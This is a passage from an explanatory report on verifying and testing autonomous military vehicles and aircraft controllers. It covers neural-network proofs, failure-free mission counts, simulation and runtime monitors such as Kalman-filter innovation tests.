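Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks. The program therefore has a limited number of inputs to try and can run the networks on each one, however complicated they are. Any collision it finds has to be replayed on the original networks, because rounding might have caused it.

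The conditions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. The program still usually found a collision in under a minute, and replays showed that the original networks also failed to prevent it. In one case, the intruder was much faster than the aircraft, and the system did not react until the intruder came within range. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's line of flight, and the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees, two values that represent the same direction but are far apart as network inputs.

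Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, faster than an airliner cruises. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. It applies only to the networks with rounded inputs, not to the original ones. The program found another collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, slightly below that range.

They also ran random simulations for comparison. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. In the collisions from 100 such batches, the aircraft using the system never flew faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882. A developer relying on the simulations might have concluded that the system failed only when the aircraft using it flew slowly.

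### No formula for a runway or a ditch

The proof about the track needed a limit on the measurement error. If the measurement comes from a camera and a neural network, finding that limit requires knowing which images the vehicle might receive at each position. A ditch can look like a dark line, a strip of nettles or a reflection of the sky, and no formula defines which patterns of pixels show a ditch. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established mathematical method for describing the range of images a system may meet in the real world.

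TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. A conventional controller then calculates the steering. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centre line.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the system in about 4,000 simulated runs, varying the weather, time of day and starting position. The aircraft could start up to 8 m from the runway centerline, so they gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and required it to stay there until the end of the 30-second run. It met this requirement in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

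The system did badly in early-morning light and at an intersection where another runway hid the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, when the runway was easy to see, because the aircraft's own shadow crossed the picture. When the researchers switched shadows off in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared. When they repeated failing runs using the true position and angle instead of the network's estimates, every run succeeded. The controller was sound, so a proof about the controller alone would not have revealed these failures.

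Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to between 82% and 86%, depending on how the researchers chose the images. The best version left the runway in 0.5% of runs. It did better than the other retrained versions at the intersection but worse along the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues considered a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never intended this prototype for real use.

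One way to attempt a proof anyway is to replace the camera with a second network that generates images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained one on 10,000 simulated runway pictures, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. It generates a picture from the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers that allow for other variation, such as where the dashes of the centre line fall. Joined to the taxiing network, it forms a single network that existing tools can analyse, with four inputs instead of 128.

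The researchers divided the possible positions and angles into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the smallest and largest steering angles the combined network could produce, and from these all the cells the aircraft could reach next. By repeating the calculation, they proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway at a reasonably small angle to the centre line will stay on the runway. If the starting angle is under 10 degrees, the aircraft will also settle near the centre line within 16 seconds and remain there.

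Both guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce. Sydney Katz and colleagues measured how closely the generator could match each of its training pictures, but those pictures all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day for later work. The proof therefore leaves out conditions such as the shadows and poor light that made TaxiNet fail in simulation. Someone would have to think of such conditions and collect pictures of them before a generator could include them.

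### Proving a probability instead

If engineers can't set a firm limit on a camera's errors, they can measure how often it makes errors of each size. Those rates change with the light. In the excerpt of results printed in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), the TaxiNet network classified the aircraft's position and angle correctly in about 91% of bright images and 39% of dark ones.

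Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, turn such counts into a guarantee in three steps:

1. They divide the vehicle's possible states into tiles, record many estimates in each, and calculate a range for how often each size of error occurs. With more data, the ranges become narrower.
2. A model checker assumes the worst error rates within those ranges and calculates the lowest possible chance that the vehicle completes its task safely.
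3. They collect new data where the vehicle will actually operate, and calculate the probability that the error rates there still fall within the original ranges.

The result gives the confidence that the model is right and the probability of success if it is. For the supply vehicle, it might be "We are 90% confident that the error rates in this valley match our model, and if they do, the vehicle has at least a 95% chance of arriving." An officer can see from this whether the doubt is about the vehicle or about how well the model fits the valley.

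In the first trial, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target point without hitting a barrier. It had no camera, and its estimate of the target's location contained random errors. The guaranteed minimum chance of success from the usual starting position was 69%. When Peper and colleagues ran the vehicle under unchanged conditions, it succeeded every time, so the guarantee was true but very cautious. They then shifted the errors in one direction. At the smallest shift they reported, success fell to about 50%, and the calculated confidence that the model still applied dropped from at least 65% to zero. They left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether the model should still count as valid, but such gradual changes are perhaps the most likely in practice.

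In the second trial, which used real image processing, a network located a toy car in noisy pictures while the car built up speed to climb a hill. Peper and colleagues report a guarantee of 99.91% from two starting states. In both, the car is already well up the slope and moving at or near its top speed.

These percentages also depend on the analyst's choices. In a version of the first trial, the guaranteed chance of success was 3.6% with tiles one unit wide and 99.98% with tiles half as wide, for the same vehicle. The overall confidence figure is the median across all tiles, so the model may fit much worse in up to half of them. The method also assumes that the camera's error at each moment is independent of its earlier errors. Under that assumption, a network that misreads one image in ten would misread ten in a row only once in ten billion times, but a shadow that stays in view for ten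 seconds could easily cause ten misreadings in a row.

### How large a system the tools can handle

Tools for checking single decisions have improved a great deal since 2017. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a yearly competition between them in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. At least four of the seven ranked tools entered a benchmark based on VGG-16, an image-recognition network with about 138 million adjustable weights. However, a tool can enter a benchmark without solving it, and checks on image networks usually cover small changes to particular pictures, not every picture a camera might take. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

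Proving properties of a closed loop, in which the network controls a moving system, is much harder. Two of the ranked tools, CORA and NNV, can also analyse closed loops, for example a car that has to keep a safe distance for a set time, but the competition tests only single decisions. The closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu, TaxiNet and the toy car describe the vehicle and its surroundings with between two and about five numbers, whereas the supply vehicle's cost map alone could have tens of thousands of cells. Peper and colleagues name scale as the most obvious limitation of their method, which needed about 23,000 transitions between states even for the toy car, with its two numbers.

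A better method can speed up verification more than a faster computer can. An earlier analysis of simpler collision-avoidance networks, with both aircraft at fixed speeds, took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran's rounding method analyzed the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor-hours. For now, closed-loop proofs are most realistic for small controllers with a few measured inputs, which is one reason to give a vehicle a simple fallback controller.

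### From "proved" to "safe"

Even if engineers have proved that the supply vehicle never leaves its track, an officer can conclude that it will travel safely only if four other things are true: staying on the track is the right requirement, the model matches how the vehicle moves, the sensor errors stay within the assumed limit, and the vehicle runs the software that the engineers analysed. The proof does not raise the chance that all four hold, which could be as low as 80% if the engineers are 95% sure of each.

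A correct proof can establish the wrong requirement. For example, a vehicle proven to stay on the track can still run over a soldier sleeping there. The early ACAS Xu proofs showed that the networks command a turn in certain situations, but in a tail chase that Bak and Tran found, the turn caused the collision.

The model of motion can be wrong too. In the track example, each correction works fully, but on a wet side slope the vehicle might also slide up to 1.4 m downhill every second. The possible offset would then grow from 2 m to 2.6, 2.9 and then 3.05 m, so after three seconds the vehicle could be in the ditch. Engineers can measure sliding on different surfaces and redo the proof with the worst value, but the vehicle may then have to drive more slowly. The autopilot of the YFQ-42A that crashed in April 2026 had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and balance, and a proof based on the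 correct values would not have covered that flight.

For vehicles that rely on cameras, the assumed limit on sensor errors is usually the proof's weakest premise. Mud on the lens or smoke across the track can push the errors past any limit measured on a clear day, and an opponent can cause both deliberately. The proof is still useful because engineers can use it to work out how much error the vehicle can tolerate. In the track example, the final offset can be as large as the largest measurement error, so keeping errors below 3 m keeps the vehicle out of the ditch if it starts near the centre. Testers can then check measured errors against that figure.

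The software on the vehicle may differ from the software in the proof in small ways that matter, such as how it rounds numbers. Guy Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding in their own program means its answers are not strictly guaranteed. The competition's rules also allow for mistakes, giving a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. An engineer might also compress a network to fit the onboard computer, or change how the camera software crops each picture. The most common change is retraining, which replaces the analysed network, so engineers have to run the proofs again each time. For the ACAS Xu networks, proving a single property could take days.

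## What tests can show, and how many are needed

A test drive uses real ground and the software the vehicle will carry, so it can reveal problems such as a wet slope or a muddy lens that a proof's mathematical description left out. But the vehicle can encounter far more situations than anyone can test.

### Coverage

The Department of Defense defines coverage as the range of input conditions, alone and in combination, under which people understand the system. Testing is adequate if it samples the operating envelope thoroughly. The guidebook lists ten weather factors, eight terrain factors and seven kinds of background activity, such as pedestrians and wildlife. If each of the 25 factors had only three settings, there would be 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, combinations. A supply vehicle making its 56-minute trip once in each combination would need about 90 million years. The department also counts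 threats and friendly forces, and says the total could easily reach billions to trillions.

Software engineers use a similar term, code coverage, for the share of a program's code that runs during a set of tests. It helps them find untested code. For example, if no test cuts the radio link, the instructions for a lost link never run, and the coverage report lists them. But the route planner could run every line of its code on the meadow map and still send the vehicle into the bog. Code coverage is even less informative for a neural network, which does the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single picture of an empty field can run all of its code.

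Testers of ordinary machines don't need to try every combination of conditions. If a truck stops in 4 m on dry gravel and 7 m on wet gravel, they have good physical reason to expect a distance in between on damp gravel. The Department of Defense warns that a learned component may have no such physical model. Boeing's experimental taxiing network did badly on clear afternoons because of the aircraft's shadow, and testers could not have predicted that by interpolating between a cloudy afternoon and a clear noon.

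### Counting missions without a failure

Since nobody can test every combination, testers take a sample and estimate how often the vehicle fails. Let a failure be any mission in which the vehicle breaks a stated requirement, and let p be the chance of a failure on one mission. The chance that n independent missions all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want this to be small for any vehicle that is too unreliable, so that such a vehicle seldom passes by luck. If they accept a chance α of being fooled, they need

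(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, n must be at least −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the testers need 299 missions.

| Failure rate to rule out | Missions without a failure | Distance for the supply vehicle | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
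| 1 in 10 | 29 | 290 km | 27 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2,990 km | about 280 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 29,950 km | about 2,800 hours |

The number of failure-free missions needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the highest acceptable failure rate. For a rate of 1 in 100, the exact number is 299. The 95% means that a vehicle failing at that rate or higher would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of completing all 299 missions without a failure. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance the vehicle is good enough.

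Good vehicles can also easily fail the test. A vehicle that fails once in 200 missions has half the allowed failure rate, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 missions without a failure. Even a vehicle that fails once in 1,000 missions has about a one in four chance of failing the test. Testers can use a plan that tolerates one failure, but it requires 473 missions. They have to choose the plan before they start, because switching to the longer plan after a failure makes it more likely that a bad vehicle passes.

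The result applies to the mixture of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 299 missions took place in snow and all succeeded, they rule out only failure rates in snow above 9.5%. A vehicle that fails on one snowy mission in 20 would still have a 21% chance of completing all 30 without a failure. Establishing the 1 in 100 figure for snow takes 299 missions in snow, and establishing it separately for eight conditions takes 2,392.

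Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles (about 442 million km) without a death. The supply vehicle needs only 2,990 km because its standard is much lower, at one failure every 1,000 km rather than one death every 148 million km. To show by driving alone that the supply vehicle kills people no more often per kilometre than American drivers do, an army would also need 442 million km without a death, which would take one vehicle about 4,700 years of nonstop driving at 3 metres per second.

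### What the count takes for granted

The formula assumes that missions are independent. Suppose the testers drive their 299 missions on ten routes, about 30 times each, and only a bog can stop the vehicle. A route either has a bog on it or doesn't, so driving it again gives no new information. The testers have therefore tried only ten cases, and ten successes rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

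Familiarity with a site can have a similar effect. *AnyTraverse* (2025) describes off-road software that calls a human operator when it meets something unfamiliar. In most of the test environments, the number of new calls levelled off after the first exposure. A low number of calls in the final week at one test site is therefore weak evidence that the software will make few calls on its first day at another.

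The formula also assumes that the test conditions represent the real ones. *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reports that the trials will take place at Camp Ripley in Minnesota. The Army expects useful data from the Minnesota winter but says that it will not replace testing in the Arctic (UA.News, *US Army to test cargo-delivery robots in winter conditions*). A poor result may not carry over to other conditions either. When soldiers tried supply robots from six companies in Hawaii in November 2026, some lacked mobility or carried their load too high to be stable. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* gives no failure rates, but it reports an Army colonel's view that a vehicle that struggles in Hawaii's jungle could still be useful in Europe.

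Researchers often make test conditions unrealistic so they can study one part of the software. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) tested a full-size off-road vehicle with a safety driver aboard. The terrain and obstacles were known in advance, and the vehicle's only sensor was a satellite and inertial navigation unit with a reported accuracy of 3.6 cm. This is a sensible way to test steering close to the point of rolling over, but it provides no evidence about finding obstacles or driving while an enemy jams satellite navigation.

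Finally, the software has to stay the same throughout testing. Suppose the supply vehicle completes 60 missions a month and its makers update the software every month. After five months it has completed 300 missions without a failure, but they are spread across five versions. The current version has completed only 60, which rule out only failure rates above about 4.9%. The problem is worse if the update is a repair. When the vehicle fails on mission 200 and engineers fix the cause, the testers cannot discard the failure and continue counting from 199, because the fix may have introduced a new fault.

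Engineers can recover some of the earlier evidence by feeding the recorded sensor readings from all 299 missions to the new version. If it gives exactly the same commands as the old version throughout a mission, it would have driven the same way, so the old success still counts. If its commands differ on, say, 40 missions, testers have to drive those 40 again in similar conditions. The recordings cannot show what would have happened next, because a vehicle that turns earlier sees different ground. This method works well after a small change to the radio software, but retraining a neural network usually changes nearly every output slightly, so almost none of the earlier evidence carries over.

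Developers of military robots value fast updates. The companies in the Hawaii trial have about 45 days to refine their systems before the next assessment, and the officer in charge told a media briefing that he fully expects better systems, MeriTalk reports. DARPA, the US military's research agency, says a strength of its off-road programme is that retraining a model now takes a day instead of weeks. An army sending vehicles to unfamiliar ground will want that speed, but it may then never complete 299 missions with any one version of the software.

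### Interventions per kilometre

Off-road vehicles are not yet reliable enough for most researchers to count failed missions. They count interventions instead, the times a person has to take over. With λ interventions per kilometre, occurring independently, the chance of completing L kilometres without one is

e^(−λL)

The Warthog research robot needed two interventions on about 1.7 km of routes when it used its route planner, or about 1.2 per kilometre. At that rate, a 10 km mission would need about 12, and the chance of needing none would be about 1 in 160,000. For 99 in 100 such missions to finish without help, the rate would have to be below about one intervention per 1,000 km. The trial was short, so the robot's true rate could be well above or below 1.2 per kilometre, but it is very unlikely to be a thousand times lower.

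Intervention rates from different trials are comparable only if people intervened for the same reasons. In the field tests for *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), an all-terrain vehicle drove five courses totalling just over 1,500 m. The operator intervened if the vehicle was about to enter terrain that could wreck it, or if it had committed to a route it could leave only by doubling back. An officer would want these counted separately, because the first kind of mistake endangers the vehicle and the second delays it. The operator then drove the vehicle past the point where it went wrong, so the trial could not show whether it would have recovered on its own. The researchers also chose goals that the vehicle could not reach by driving straight or just following a trail, which would make the intervention rate higher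 than on easy ground.

### Results from larger trials

Thoresen and colleagues tested their Norwegian vehicle, a tracked Milrem Themis named Tor, on benchmark routes through open fields and forests and along dirt roads and narrow trails. It navigated by its own sensors and a local map, without a predefined path or precise satellite positions. Tor handled open terrain and wide vehicle tracks but struggled in dense vegetation and narrow passages. Some of its decisions were partly random, so one success on a forest route is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed, and testers would have to repeat each route many times. The researchers conclude that the software is not ready for operational use.

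The European Land Robot Trial (ELROB) of June 2026 found much the same weaknesses in other vehicles. Twenty-one teams took part at the Thun training area in Switzerland, in five scenarios that included a convoy, casualty rescue and a "mule" task of carrying supplies. *ELROB 2026* (2026), a review by the organiser, Fraunhofer FKIE, reports that many systems had serious difficulty in woods, especially in narrow passages or when something moved in front of them. The judges saw substantial progress, but no system fully met all the requirements. Diehl Defence won the mule task for the second time running, according to Shephard Media's *Uncrewed ground vehicles put to the test as NATO eyes autonomous shift* (2026). The organiser's review names winners but gives no distances or interventions, so it does not show how often even a winning vehicle would fail.

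DARPA published more encouraging results from its RACER programme. For the programme's fourth experiment, in late 2023, two teams took driverless vehicles to military training areas in Texas with trees, creek crossings and hidden ditches. Neither team had driven there or seen sensor data from the site, and DARPA gave them no practice runs. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), the vehicles completed over 30 runs of 3 to 10 miles, more than 150 miles in all, at up to 30 miles per hour, and did equally well at night. Army Technology describes another RACER experiment with more than 55 driverless runs of about 4 to 11 miles.

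In January 2026 DARPA announced that its RACER programme was ending after eight experiments. *RACER's finish line* (2026) reports that vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in the final tests, and that soldiers used them for long-range reconnaissance in an exercise in November 2025. It does not say how many runs there were, and its only evidence of how well the system worked for those soldiers is a sergeant's praise.

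RACER's courses in Texas were about 5 to 16 km long, so a run is roughly comparable to one of the supply vehicle's missions. If the vehicles made exactly 30 runs and all succeeded, the formula rules out failure rates above 9.5%. But DARPA reports only the successful runs. If six more had failed, the failure rate could be as high as about 30%. The runs also came from two teams with different software. If each team made half of them, its 15 runs would rule out only failure rates above 18%, even if none failed. DARPA also let the teams improve their software on site, so the later runs may not have tested the same version as the earlier ones. The experiment is good evidence that such vehicles can cross unfamiliar ground at speed, but an officer who wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 would need about 20 times as many runs from each team, with the software unchanged throughout.

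The Pentagon planned its own comparison, GroundBreaker 1, for mid-October 2026 at Camp Grafton in North Dakota. Service members were to operate robots from industry in realistic field conditions and comment on their usability and effectiveness, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (2026). No results appear to have been published by early December. Even good results might not include a failure rate, since the main purpose was to pick vendors for further contracts.

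### Choosing conditions with an experimental design

If testers can afford only a few runs, they can at least choose them well. Suppose they want to try the supply vehicle by day and night, on dry and wet ground, in short and tall grass. There are eight combinations, but four runs are enough to include every pair of settings:

| Run | Light | Ground | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Short |
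| 2 | Day | Wet | Tall |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Tall |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Short |

If the vehicle always fails in tall grass at night, run 3 will reveal it. The reduction in runs grows quickly with the number of factors. With 25 factors and three settings each, there are 850 billion combinations, but a few dozen runs can include every pair of settings. The Department of Defense recommends this kind of statistical planning, which it calls "scientific test and analysis techniques", to get good coverage from limited testing.

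The design also assumes that no failure needs three settings at once. If the vehicle fails only in tall, wet grass at night, all four runs succeed. Testers can include every group of three settings instead, but in this example that takes all eight combinations. The design doesn't give a failure rate either. It helps find failures that occur nearly every time a pair of settings comes up, but a vehicle whose decisions vary as much as Tor's could get through run 3 by luck.

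### Simulation, and whether to believe it

A simulator can run many missions at once, faster than real time and without damaging vehicles. The Department of Defense expects high-performance computers to examine software over trillions of scenarios, far more than the formula requires, but this would measure the failure rate in the simulated world.

The ground is the hardest part to simulate. *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025) explains that the accuracy of off-road motion models depends on how the vehicle and terrain interact, which no sensor on the vehicle measures directly. The study uses a standard protocol in which engineers give two robots a wide range of driving commands on six kinds of terrain and record how they move. It also proposes a measure of how unpredictable a vehicle's response to commands is.

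A NATO group has built a simulation framework for off-road vehicles, which Jayakumar, in *Off-Road Mobility Assessment Methods and Tools for Autonomous Military Ground Systems*, describes. Its test mission sends two crewed and two uncrewed vehicles on a reconnaissance, divided into 35 segments with features such as soft soil, a ditch, tall grass and a deer crossing. The lidar model includes false echoes and the distortion that movement causes. The soil model builds on a classic equation for how far a wheel or track sinks:

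pressure = k × depthⁿ

k measures the stiffness of the soil, and n measures how quickly its resistance grows as the vehicle sinks. For some soft clays, n is about 0.5, so if rain halves k, the vehicle sinks four times as deep. A simulator that was accurate in June could therefore be badly wrong in November if it still uses June's value of k.

To validate the simulator, the NATO group planned to check whether simulated position, speed and tilt match recordings from a real vehicle. It also planned to vary the weather, sensor noise and load within realistic limits, and to compare the spread of results in simulation with the spread in physical tests. Some of the group's 220 measures concern the simulator and others the vehicle's performance. When Jayakumar presented the work, the simulated mission was still in progress and the comparison with real vehicles was still to come.

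Engineers compare such everyday quantities because checking the failure rate itself would take too many real missions. If the simulator predicts fewer than one failure in 1,000 missions, confirming that on real ground takes 2,995 missions, which is the testing the simulator was meant to replace. Every real drive, however, yields thousands of readings of slip and tilt, so a few dozen drives can expose a poor model. Relying on these readings assumes that a simulator that matches ordinary driving is also right about the rare events that cause failures. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it omits a hazard, such as wire in grass, that stops one real mission in 50. This alone adds an average of 1 failure in 1,000 missions to the estimate, and another billion simulated missions would not reduce it.

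A cheaper vehicle is another kind of model. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drives off road at 6 to 10 metres per second with all of its autonomy software on board. Engineers can test planning and computing delays on such a truck. The terrain is still full-size, though, so a log 10 cm thick is as large relative to the small truck as a 50 cm log would be to the full-size one.

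### Mixing real and simulated parts

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real equipment with simulation. In a live test, real people use real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive test the computer simulates both. For example, the supply vehicle might drive across an empty field while a computer adds the laser returns of a simulated soldier to its lidar readings. The tracks slip on real mud and the brakes have to stop several tonnes, but nobody is hurt if the vehicle fails to stop. The testers could repeat this 100 times in a day, with the soldier in a different place each time.

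Tests that add simulated readings to a vehicle's real sensor data have to assume that the added readings look like real ones and arrive with the same delay. That is plausible for a soldier standing on a track, but less so for one lying in tall grass, who flattens some stems and is hidden by others. If the simulator draws the body too clearly, the vehicle will stop in the test but fail to stop for a real soldier.

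### Searching for failures

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on missions that go well. Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to find failures. The program chooses the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors or gusts of wind. It scores points when the vehicle fails or comes close to failing, and loses points for unlikely disturbances. Over many runs, it learns to produce the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

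Take the controller from the track example. Each second it removes half of the sideways offset it measures, and there is a ditch 3 m from the centre line on either side. This time there is no firm limit on the measurement error. Instead, errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, and each is independent of the last. The vehicle starts in the centre. A single error of 6 m would put it in the ditch, but over three seconds the most likely way in is this:

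| Second | Measurement error, always to the same side | Offset afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 m | 0.6 m |
| 2 | 2.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 3 | 4.6 m | 3.0 m |

This sequence is about 70 times as likely as two perfect measurements followed by a 6 m error. The vehicle would be in a ditch after three seconds in about one of every 6 million random simulation runs. Engineers can also use the search result to look for physical causes, such as a shadow creeping across the track, which could produce a growing error of this kind.

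The search also relies on an assumed probability for each disturbance. If real errors tend to persist from one second to the next, the sequence in the table is far more common than the bell curve implies. A failure found this way may exist only in the simulator, so testers should try to reproduce it on a real vehicle where they safely can. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence than a proof, because the program may not have tried the disturbances that cause them.

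Importance sampling estimates how often failures happen. Testers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Suppose fog is present on 1% of missions. The testers run 1,000 simulated missions, 500 of them in fog. Fog is 50 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each foggy failure counts as only 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. If 50 foggy missions fail and no clear ones do, the estimated failure rate is

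50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. With ordinary sampling, 1,000 missions would include about ten in fog, and there would be a 37% chance of seeing no failure at all.

The method works only if the testers have guessed correctly where the failures are. Each clear mission counts as 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 missions, so a single failure in clear weather would triple the estimate. The testers also need to know how common fog is. If 3% of missions have fog instead of 1%, the true failure rate is 3 in 1,000, and an opponent can raise that rate further with smoke grenades.

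## Detecting failures while the vehicle is operating

Tests cannot uncover every failure, so the vehicle also needs a way to detect problems during the mission. A runtime monitor is software that checks the vehicle as it operates and gives a warning when something seems wrong. It helps only if its warnings come in time and most normal driving does not trigger them.

### Faults, errors and failures

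A fault, such as a cracked cable or a gap in a network's training data, can cause an error, which is a wrong value inside the system. A failure occurs when the vehicle's behaviour breaks a requirement. In the meadow, the fault might be that the training data included no bogs. The error is then the cost of 1 for cell B3, and the failure is the vehicle sinking. The error may exist for an hour before the vehicle reaches the bog, and a monitor that detects it in that hour can prevent the failure.

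In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) divide faults into development faults, physical faults and interaction faults, which include using a system in conditions it was not designed for. They point out that engineers can rarely tell from a picture whether it will trigger a development or physical fault.

If the lidar cable breaks, the readings stop, and a simple timer can detect that. The failure is silent when a network mistakes a bog for grass, because the network still outputs a traversal cost on time, in the right format and within the normal range. It may also report high confidence. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* that a network can be very confident and badly wrong about pictures unlike its training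 data. In one of their examples, a network placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. The planner may give no warning either. Kang and Seo (2026) point out in *CUSP* that when every path ahead is dangerous, the software picks the least dangerous one and carries on.

### Limit checks and comparisons

A limit check compares a value with a fixed bound. PX4, open-source autopilot software for drones, accepts satellite positions only after the receiver has met several conditions for ten seconds. By default, these include at least six satellites and an expected horizontal error below 3 m. The supply vehicle might check that its tilt stays under 15 degrees and that a new lidar scan arrives every half second. Such rules are short enough to verify, but they miss wrong values that fall within the limits, such as a mistaken cost of 1, which is normal for grass.

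Comparing independent sensors can expose a wrong value that looks normal alone. If the tracks are turning at 3 metres per second but successive lidar scans show almost no movement, the tracks are probably spinning in mud. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, but with a third the software can use the two that agree. PX4 can also run several position estimators at once, each using a different combination of sensors, and select the one whose data are most consistent. By default it runs only one, which protects against a sensor that stops sending data but not against one that sends badly wrong data.

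Comparing sensors does not reveal an error they share. Two cameras behind the same muddy window may agree, and neither a camera nor a lidar can detect soft ground under grass.

Valentin and colleagues check a network's output against the known shape of a runway. The network estimates where the four corners appear in the picture and how large its errors are likely to be. The software finds the aircraft position that best fits those estimates, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and measures the remaining mismatch. When they artificially shifted the far end of the runway by 184 m, the mismatch was clearly larger than in normal cases. But if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated, the corners can fit a wrong position exactly, and the check misses the error. A meadow is harder still to check because it has no known shape.

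### The innovation test

Vehicles commonly use a Kalman filter to combine satellite fixes with inertial measurements. The filter predicts the vehicle's position from its last position and measured movement, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new fix. The gap between the predicted and measured positions is the innovation. The filter also calculates how large the gap should normally be, which allows a test of each fix. If errors to the east and north are independent, the test value is

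q = (east gap / expected east spread)² + (north gap / expected north spread)²

More generally, q = rᵀS⁻¹r, where r is the innovation and S is its expected covariance, which also accounts for correlated errors. If the filter's assumptions hold, q follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measured number. For two measured numbers, q exceeds 9.21 1% of the time.

Suppose a fix lies 6 m east and 2 m north of the predicted position, and the expected spread is 2 m in each direction. Then q = 3² + 1² = 10, and the filter rejects the fix. If the expected spread were 4 m, q would be 2.5 and the same fix would pass. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) explains that the test doesn't require the true position but relies on consistent estimates.

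Engineers can check the expected spread by averaging q over many fixes. With two numbers per fix, the average should be 2. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns that this check is misleading if it includes only the fixes that passed the test. Suppose the real spread is twice the expected spread. The average over all fixes is then 8, but the test rejects about a third of them and the rest average only 3.7, which makes the error look much smaller than it is.

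With one fix per second and a 1% threshold, the supply vehicle would reject about 33 good fixes on a 56-minute trip, so stopping after every rejection would be impractical. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the ground-vehicle version of this open-source autopilot reacts only when two of three scores, for compass, position and velocity, stay above a limit for one second, and by default it then stops the vehicle. Lowering the limit gives an earlier warning but can cause needless stops in hard turns or on rough ground, while raising it lets the vehicle stray further before it stops.

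ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes test ratios with a rejection limit of 1, which typically stay below 0.3 in flight when the sensors are good. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* plots the flight log from an incident in which interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted a drone's satellite-based position and velocity readings. The test ratios for both rose above the failsafe limit of 0.8, and the drone soon switched to landing.

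A sudden jump is easier to detect than a slow drift. Suppose a receiver fault or an opponent shifts the fixes by an extra 0.3 m every second, and the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each fix. The gap between each fix and the estimate levels off at 1.5 m. With an expected spread of 2 m, q is only about 0.6, so every fix passes the test, yet after 100 seconds the estimated position is almost 30 m off. A long disagreement can also defeat the test, because ArduPilot's filter usually resets to the satellite position after about seven seconds. PX4 cannot automatically detect false satellite data at start-up, because it has no earlier position to compare with.

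### Inputs unlike the training data

Another approach, out-of-distribution detection, looks for inputs unlike the network's training data. The simplest version measures a few properties of each picture, such as brightness, and flags values that were rare in the training pictures. More complex versions compare the picture's content with the training data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends looking for gradual changes across many inputs as well as single unusual inputs. For example, if a network was trained on summer fields, a single picture of brown grass in late autumn may not be unusual, but a thousand in a row are.

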